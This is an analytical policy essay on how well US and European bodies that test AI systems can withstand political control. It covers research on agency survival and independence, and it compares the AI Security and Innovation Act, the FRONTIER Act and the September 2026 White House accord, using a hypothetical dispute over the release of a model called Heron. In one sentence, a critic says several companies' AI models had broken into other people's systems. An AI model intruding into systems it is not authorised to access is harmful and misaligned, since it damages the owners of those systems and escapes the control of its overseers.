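Protected agencies may also last longer because Congress chooses to protect the ones that already have powerful supporters. An agency that airlines or pensioners value might have survived without any protection. Lewis controls for an agency's size, its type of work and whether government was divided when it began, and still finds that the protections matter. But he had no direct measure of outside support, which he says would have been ideal, so the true effect of the law is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

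The 50-year figures are also mostly projections, because the data end in 1997 and only agencies created in the first two years covered could have reached that age. A fixed term probably protects less now that *Trump v. Slaughter* has weakened removal protection.

Building protections into an agency may even prompt a later government to reorganise it. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traces every agency in Sweden's executive administration from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganise agencies to remove protections that earlier governments built into them.

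### How researchers score formal independence

Researchers compare agencies in different countries by scoring their legal rules. Gilardi scores each regulator from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). The score is the average of five parts: the status of the agency's head, that of its board, its relationship with government and parliament, its control over its money and organisation, and its powers. The table applies his questions about the agency's head to an invented AI testing agency.

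| Question about the head | Rule at the invented agency | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How long is the term? | Five years | 0.60 |
| Who appoints the head? | The government collectively | 0.25 |
| When can the head lose the job? | Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.67 |
| May the head hold another government office? | No | 1.00 |
| Can the appointment be renewed? | Once | 0.50 |
| Does the law require the head to be independent? | No | 0.00 |

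If the six questions count equally, the head scores 0.50, which adds 0.10 to the agency's total. If parliament then let ministers dismiss the head at will, the score on the third question would fall from 0.67 to 0, but the total would fall by only about 0.02. The change that the American commissioners fought in the Supreme Court would hardly affect this index, although it could determine whether the head dares to publish an unwelcome result.

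Gilardi scored 106 regulators on their independence, and none was fully independent. The highest score was 0.83, and about a fifth scored 0 because a ministry regulated directly. Regulators of telecommunications and electricity scored about twice as high on average as regulators of medicines, food safety and the environment. This fits his argument that governments make regulators independent so that investors will trust their commitments, since cables and power stations need private investors. Government-run AI safety testing is more like the regulation of medicines, food safety and the environment, so governments may have less reason to make it independent.

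*Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, by Hanretty and Koop, criticises indices of this kind. It uses data from 175 agencies to estimate which legal rules tend to go together, then gives more weight to the rules that best separate independent agencies from dependent ones. A ban on holding other public offices was a good indicator, but the source of an agency's funding was almost no help. Hanretty and Koop dropped the question of who appoints the agency's head because the answers did not fit the pattern. The rules that best separate the two groups are not necessarily the ones that matter most in a crisis.

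### Whether the law predicts what happens

Hanretty and Koop used these scores to test whether regulators with more legal independence are also more independent in practice. They collected data on the terms of office of 321 heads of 87 European regulators. On average, about 9 per cent of changes of government led to a new head within six months. Judging from their estimates, that figure would be about four percentage points lower for a regulator with clearly above-average legal independence than for an average one.

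That benefit is modest and appears only after adjusting for differences between countries. The simple correlation between legal independence and the study's overall measure of actual independence was 0.03, practically zero. One likely reason is that governments that respect their regulators feel less need to protect them by law. German regulators, for instance, have little legal independence on Gilardi's index, yet Germany's financial regulator scores far higher on actual independence than its Greek counterpart. To close the gap, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and give its regulator some of the strongest legal protection in the sample.

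The strength of a country's rule of law mattered about twice as much as legal independence. The result for legal independence is somewhat fragile because it loses statistical significance when Hanretty and Koop count new agency heads within nine or twelve months instead of six.

According to Hanretty and Koop, Martino Maggetti studied regulators in ten European countries and did not find that legal independence had an important influence on their independence in practice. Older agencies and those in European networks of regulators were more independent. If age does help, new AI testing agencies start at a disadvantage. Hanretty and Koop found no significant effect of age, but they caution that their data could not test it properly.

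Both of Hanretty and Koop's measures come from research on central banks. In 1992, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where central-bank governors changed often. Frequent dismissals may have led to loose monetary policy, but high inflation may also have led to dismissals. Either way, legal independence was a poor guide to actual independence in countries where politicians ignored the law.

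### Losing the work without losing the agency

None of these counts would show whether a government had left an agency in place but changed what it does. Fixed terms delay a president's control of an agency less than one might expect. Lewis cites Snyder and Weingast's finding that presidents gained control of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, in about two years on average by filling vacancies. In Denmark, the head of the environment agency resigned two years after a centre-right government took office. According to Hanretty and Koop, he thought the government wanted to underfund environmental work.

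Enforcement figures can reveal such changes. In August 2017 the Environmental Integrity Project, an American campaign group, compared how four presidents had enforced pollution law from their inauguration in January to the end of July.

| New president | Civil cases against polluters | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1993 | 45 | $25 million |
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 31 | $30 million |
| Obama, 2009 | 34 | $36 million |
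| Trump, 2017 | 26 | $12 million |

Penalties under Trump totalled 60 per cent less than the average for the other three presidents, and there were 29 per cent fewer cases. All four had just taken over from a president of the other party, so the usual handover slowdown can't easily explain the difference. But the period is short, one large settlement can distort the total, and most of the cases had probably begun under the previous president. The group also had a point of view, since a former head of civil enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran it. The EPA kept its name and legal powers throughout, so Lewis's method would have recorded no change.

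An agency can weaken without a change of government. The number of EPA inspections roughly halved between 2010 and 2018, and most of that decline came under Obama, while the agency's budget was shrinking. Researchers who looked only at 2017 and 2018 might blame Trump for a decline that began years before he took office.

In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They found that turnover among political appointees followed changes of president, but turnover among career officials did not. Career officials who stayed under a president of the other party may have performed worse, as the contracts they managed had cost overruns about 8 per cent above the average overrun.

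A government can still push experts out by making it harder for them to stay. In 2019 the Agriculture Department moved most of its Economic Research Service, which publishes studies of farming and food, from Washington to Kansas City. The department said the move would save money and bring staff closer to farmers. Critics suspected it of trying to weaken an agency whose findings were sometimes unwelcome. Nearly two-thirds of the affected staff at the service and a sister agency declined to move or did not reply by the deadline. The GAO reported in 2022 that staff numbers and output had largely recovered after about two years, but that most of the staff were new and less experienced.

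### A survival calculation

Small risks add up over several changes of government. Suppose a testing body has a 20 per cent chance of losing its function at each change, and that nobody restores a function once it is lost. If the risks are independent, the body has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its function through one change and about a 51 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512) of keeping it through three. The US presidency changed party three times in the eight years from January 2017 to January 2025.

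| Risk at each change | Chance of keeping the function through three changes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 30% | 34% |

The 20 per cent is an assumption. It happens to be close to the 18 per cent chance, worked out above from Lewis's averages, that an agency ends during a term under a president of the other party. But that figure includes agencies whose work continued elsewhere, and leaves out agencies that kept their names but stopped doing their work.

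To see how much that second omission could matter, suppose the 20 per cent consists of a 5 per cent chance of abolition and a 15 per cent chance that a body keeps its name but loses its function. Suppose also that bodies that have lost their function face a 5 per cent chance of abolition at each later change. Of 100 bodies that were working at the start, about 86 would still exist after three changes, but only 51 would still be doing their job. A researcher who checked the government manual would count the other 35 as survivors.

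Agencies also differ in how vulnerable they are. If half of them face a risk of 5 per cent at each change of government and the other half 35 per cent, the average is still 20 per cent. But after three changes, about three-quarters of the survivors come from the safer half, and the average risk among survivors has fallen to about 12 per cent. Old agencies such as the FDA are survivors in this sense, so their long lives are a poor guide to the prospects of an agency that has faced only one or two changes.

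### New and small AI evaluators

The American data exclude research institutions and offices too small to be listed in the government manual, so they might not have included an agency like CAISI. CAISI also lacks the legal features that Lewis linked to long life. The Commerce Department created it without a statute under a Democratic president, and from January 2025 it faced a Republican president whose party also controlled Congress. By Lewis's results, it would be among the agencies most likely to disappear. Its survival is therefore a little surprising, though less so if survival is judged by whether it still publishes assessments.

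A return to divided government would normally lower an agency's risk of abolition, but it would protect CAISI less than most agencies because the president can close or reorganise the centre without Congress's approval.

Hanretty and Koop's measure works badly for bodies this young, which have been through too few changes of government for their scores to predict much about the next one. CAISI has been through one, so it can only score 0 or 100 per cent. It scores 100 because its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, less than a month after Trump took office. Britain's AISI has been through two, since Hanretty and Koop also count a new prime minister from the same party.

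The evidence about staff probably carries over better. Small agencies did not clearly have shorter lives in Lewis's data, whether he measured size by a separate budget line or by the amount of the first budget. But a small evaluator depends on a few people with rare skills. The Economic Research Service needed about two years to rebuild, and it studies a subject that changes slowly. An AI evaluator that lost its experts for two years would miss several generations of models, and its old tests might be too easy for the next generation.

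## Proposals to protect AI oversight from political control

An evaluator is harder to dismantle if a law requires it to exist, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish CAISI by law. Two other designs rely less on government testers. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 under which they check themselves and the president's appointees supervise.

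Each design takes some means of control away from politicians and leaves others. In the table, "open" marks those that a politician could still use.

| Means of control | Statute for the government tester | Licensed private auditors | Self-regulation under the White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Open; the Commerce Secretary appoints the director | Moves to the auditor's licence | The company picks the auditor; the president picks the supervisors |
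| Budget | Open; Congress votes the money | Mostly closed; developers hire the auditors | Closed; companies pay |
| Choice of tests | Open | Partly open; officials approve each auditor's methods | Companies choose |
| Publication | Open; the director may publish but need not | Mostly closed; developers must publish the main findings | No duty to publish |
| Final decision | The developer's, but export controls remain | The developer's, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | The developer's, but export controls remain |
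| Exemptions | Open; taking part is voluntary | Partly open; officials can raise the size at which the rules apply | Companies that did not sign are exempt |
| Appeal | Nothing new | A hearing, then a federal court | None |

### A statute for the government's testers

The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a statutory basis within NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A president could then no longer close the centre by order, and American agencies with a statutory basis have lasted longer than those without one. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 in June 2026 to send the bill to the full House.

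The bill would also require the White House to include the centre's director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. In June 2026 the first discussions about Fable 5 apparently took place without the head of CAISI. The centre would also have to publish a definition of the frontier systems it covers, unlike the NSA, whose threshold is classified.

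Transformer supports the bill because a centre with a legal basis would be harder for a hostile administration to abolish and might attract more talent. That is probably right, but the bill protects the centre's existence much better than its work. The mid-June text gives the director no fixed term or protection from removal. It says the director "may" publish an assessment but doesn't require anyone to do so. The law would not have prevented officials from telling CAISI to stop publishing in June 2026.

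The confidentiality rules could even make the gap in publication permanent, because the centre could not disclose information from a developer without the developer's consent. The centre can download a Chinese open-weight model and report on it without consent, but it depends on the developer for most of what it learns about an unreleased American model. Some such rule is necessary, because developers would cooperate less if the centre could publish their secrets. A duty to publish at least the scores and the testers' conclusion would have allowed both confidentiality and public reporting.

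After the Supreme Court's ruling on removal, Congress may no longer be able to protect the director from dismissal. A publication deadline would be legally safer because it doesn't limit whom the president can dismiss.

The bill authorises $20 million a year, compared with $100 million in an earlier draft, according to FedScoop. Transformer reports that members had prepared amendments for a larger sum, but a procedural rule held them to the House spending ceiling. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee put off the question of funding. Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the funding should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed, but that he did not want to endanger the bill.

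An authorisation also only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The law would expire after five years, so a majority that disliked the centre could end it by not renewing the law. If Congress passed it in 2027, it would expire in 2032, under the president elected in 2028.

The bill permits but does not require the Commerce Secretary to study whether the centre should leave NIST and become a separate agency within the department. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, Defense or State departments, because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth. Energy has national security laboratories, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Defense has been fighting Anthropic in court. Moving the centre to another department would change which interest competes with safety, but a cabinet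 member whom the president can dismiss would still be in charge.

### Mandatory tests and emergency orders

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a much stronger law in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers of the most advanced models to take part. Developers would have to hand over what the department requested, possibly including a model's code and weights, and could not release a model until they had complied. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

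The bill would require evaluation but not licensing, because a developer would have to cooperate with the tests but would not have to pass them. The difference might be small in practice, because an Energy Secretary who wanted to delay Heron, the hypothetical model, could keep asking its developer for more material. Unlike the other proposals for government testing, the bill would stop a reckless developer from avoiding the tests, but it would also give a president a new way to hold back a company he dislikes.

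Some opponents conclude that no official should have the power to license or stop AI models, because every power that Congress creates passes to whoever wins the next election. The libertarian Cato Institute makes a version of this argument, fearing a president who punishes "woke" models. Progressives have a similar fear. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could now secretly give the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, early access to a new model before an election.

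Even if Congress creates no new power over AI models, a president still has export controls, and the government stopped Fable 5 without any law on such models. To be consistent, opponents of licensing would have to support narrowing those controls as well, and accept that officials could then only make requests if a released model began helping people attack hospitals.

The Center for American Progress prefers a temporary, limited power to restrict models. Any restriction would trigger mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override, whichever law the government used. The FRONTIER Act contains a detailed version of this idea, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term roughly means a danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

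The Secretary would act in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. Before issuing one, he must hear the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing that there is no time. He must send the order to Congress within three days. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons, and lasts 90 days. He can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding. He must publish final orders and explain any redactions, and the developer can challenge them in a federal court in Washington.

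These limits would have allowed something very similar to the events of June 2026. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and a provisional order could last 45. Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. A Secretary who let the provisional order lapse would never have to publish it or defend it in court on any other grounds. Still, Anthropic would have been better off. The Secretary would have had to describe the danger with reasonable precision, state the conditions for lifting the order, and name a fix if one existed. Anthropic could also have had a hearing at which the Secretary had to prove his case, although he would have chosen the hearing officer.

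The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. This is the bill's best protection against another improvised export ban, but it applies only if such a risk is the government's real reason. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, for instance, did not mention cyberattacks. A later Secretary could cite trade or foreign espionage, and the developer would have to prove that the real reason was fear of a catastrophe.

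The bill that Anthropic has promoted would require the department to persuade a judge before stopping a release, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a judge would decide weeks after the release was stopped. Getting a judge's approval first might take too long in a real emergency, but a later ruling cannot give a company back the customers it lost in the meantime.

A congressional override of restrictions on AI models is hard to design. The FRONTIER Act only requires the Secretary to notify Congress. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote of its chambers alone. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto, and a president who had just restricted a model would probably do so. Congress could avoid this problem by making every restriction expire on a fixed date unless a new law extends it. A president who wanted to keep a model off the market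 would then have to persuade Congress to pass that law.

### Private auditors with a government licence

The FRONTIER Act's other main subject is auditing. The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June 2026. The draft would have had CAISI certify auditors for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Transformer attributes the draft's failure to that provision, which was too broad for most Democrats. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of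 Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

The bill sets different duties for large and very large AI developers. A large developer, which spends at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, must publish its safety rules and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows them. A very large developer, with at least $10 billion of such spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough.

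The verifier reports at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the report before officials see it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State attorneys general can also ask to receive the reports. A verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The verifier cannot stop a release, and the developer may reject its advice, but the department then receives the verifier's written opinion of the developer's response.

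Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, thinks licensed private verifiers can keep up with the science. The law would set one public standard, several verifiers would compete to find better ways of testing whether AI systems meet it, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier that did poor work. Private verifiers can also pay higher salaries than a federal laboratory, and a White House official can't order them to stop publishing. If one collapses or gives in to pressure, the others can continue the work.

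Whether such auditors are independent depends largely on who chooses them, who pays them and who can disqualify them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can disqualify the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit of large developers | The developer | The developer, but not according to the result | Nobody, because the auditor needs no licence |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier of very large developers | The developer, among licensed firms | The developer, as the client | The Under Secretary of Commerce |
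| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | A pool of industry fees | The clearinghouse |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Nobody outside the company |

In the first two rows, the developer is the auditor's client, as with the EU's notified bodies. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to report their funding sources. But the bill itself does not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one, though the department's regulations might.

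Politicians could pressure the verifier through its licence. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who must approve every element of a verifier's plan and must revoke the licence on certain findings, including that models the verifier approved "fail to achieve" acceptable levels of risk reduction. The bill defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No test can measure that balance, because it depends on what one considers a benefit.

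Suppose a verifier finds Heron's safeguards adequate, but the Under Secretary wants to hurt Heron's developer. He can find that Heron's benefits don't outweigh its risks and conclude that the verifier therefore failed too. The verifier could sue under general administrative law, but a small firm might not survive the lawsuit. Every other verifier would notice, and the next to examine a Heron model might be stricter than the evidence justified. The same pressure would make verifiers more lenient toward a developer the president liked.

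The bill strengthens this pressure by making licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits by victims of an AI catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct. Without that immunity, few firms might take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But it leaves the Under Secretary as almost the only person a verifier has to fear. Verifiers must prove their independence from the AI industry but not from the government. Expert panels would advise on licences but could not overrule the Under Secretary.

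Sending copies to state attorneys general makes it harder for an administration to suppress a report, because it does not appoint these officials, and some belong to the other party and might be glad to embarrass it. State attorneys general could also sue a developer that broke the rules. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's case, so a US attorney general who wanted to protect the developer could sue first and then proceed slowly.

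At the state level, Illinois's SB 315 also concerns outside audits of frontier developers. California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so a different politician would have controlled who could enter the audit market. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment gives officials less discretion than licensing, but it also does less to keep out incompetent auditors.

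The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers on outside auditing, transparency about catastrophic risks and incident reporting. Parts of AB 1405 might survive, because it regulates the auditors. One national standard would spare developers from satisfying dozens of auditors with different rules, but it would also remove state regulation as a substitute for federal oversight. When the federal vaccine committee stopped working, several states issued their own recommendations because federal law left them the power to do so.

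The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit, so that developers don't choose their own. The Federation recommends private auditors partly because it expects the Supreme Court's recent rulings to make federal agencies more partisan. But the clearinghouse would be under government oversight, and whoever ran it could assign the harshest auditor to a company out of favour. Choosing auditors at random from a public list would prevent most of that.

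The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the classified tests under the present executive order. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not need developers' fees because their agreements restrict outside work. However, the Defense Department would select them and holds many of their contracts, so they might hesitate to clear a model from a company that the department considers a supply chain risk.

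### The White House accord

Trump signed the "Super Intelligence" safety accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an external auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

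Company boards have long overseen financial accounts in a similar way, but financial auditors work under laws and a public standard, and an investor who relies on a false report can sue. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that "they have to self-police", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

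Trump also promised supervision, and on 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

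On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set deadlines. CNA (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards, and the board committee "will aim" to have met to review compliance. The White House's statement, as reported, did not specify what would count as an independent auditor or whether anyone outside the company would see the audit.

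The accord's main advantage is speed. A company that meets these dates will have an external auditor about three months after signing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its regulations, and companies would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first licence. The accord also creates no new power to refuse a release, so it should satisfy people who think no government should have that power. Shrikanth Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that it balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate. The signatories accepted in the text that it may make sense to make the steps law later, so the accord could serve as a trial.

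Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of "so much faith in self-policing" after several companies' models had broken into other people's systems. The companies choose the auditor, and AP notes that they were already doing some of what they promised. Microsoft did not sign, and a company that did could postpone an audit under commercial pressure without breaking any law.

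The accord is also more open to political control than it appears, because its supervisors have powers that do not come from it. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies for misleading the public, and might treat a broken promise of an audit as deception. Michael's department buys AI systems and is in court with Anthropic. A company that received a critical phone call from one of them would have to guess whether it was about safety, and would have no public standard to cite in its defense. The president could also be lenient with a friendly company by not calling it.

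### The bills after the November elections

None of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on that bill after it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They could demand CAISI's unpublished assessments and the secret testing framework without passing any law, because committees with a majority can issue subpoenas. Passing legislation would be harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump could also veto a bill that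 limits his power over AI models, and Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him.

This makes the Republican co-sponsors of the current bills important, but they may withdraw their support. Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Leaving the stronger state laws in place would preserve a second source of oversight but would probably lose some Republican votes.

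The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has two Democratic chairs and one Republican chair. Its members plan to help write AI bills and to inform Congress quickly when a system malfunctions. Outside groups are asking for more. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that the coalition, Chamber of Progress, made its call two days after the election.

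Democrats have attacked Trump's control over model releases, but many of them also want the government to have stronger powers over developers. An administration they distrust would hold those powers, so they have good reason to limit them with deadlines and court review. They have less reason to make those limits strict if they expect to win the presidency in 2028.

### One release dispute under the three designs

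Suppose Heron's developer plans to release it on 1 May. In April a tester finds that Heron can write working attacks on power station software. The developer says a new filter blocks these attacks. The Commerce Secretary wants Heron stopped, partly because the president dislikes the developer.

If Congress had passed only the AI Security and Innovation Act, the finding would come from the government's own centre. Its director could warn the National Security Council but could not block the release. The developer would make that decision unless the Secretary used export controls to take it over. The centre could keep its results secret, so the public might hear that Heron was dangerous without learning whether the filter worked. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could also keep asking for more information until the developer missed its release date.

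Under the FRONTIER Act, the finding would come from a verifier that the developer had chosen. Suppose the verifier tests the filter and finds no imminent danger. The Commerce Secretary can still issue a provisional order on 1 May without the verifier's agreement, but he has to inform Congress by 4 May. If the developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day, 11 May, the Secretary must decide by 10 June. If he issues no final order, the restrictions on Heron end on 15 June. If he does issue one, the developer can challenge it in court, where the verifier's report would be strong evidence against the order. The Secretary can therefore restrict Heron for about six weeks before a judge can overrule him.

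Under the accord, the company's own auditor would report the finding to the board committee, and the company would decide. But the accord would not prevent a member of the Super Intelligence Force from asking the company to wait, or the Secretary from sending an export control letter if the company refused. The company formally has the most freedom under this design, but in practice its freedom would depend on how badly it needed the government's goodwill.

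Suppose instead that the president likes Heron's developer, the filter doesn't work, and the White House wants the release to go ahead quietly. The director of the government's centre could withhold the finding that the filter doesn't work, and would have reason to fear being fired for publishing it. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who had asked for the verifier's reports would receive this one. The developer would also have to publish a summary within 30 days, although Heron might already be on sale by then. Under the accord, the finding would go to the board committee, but no one else would have to be told.
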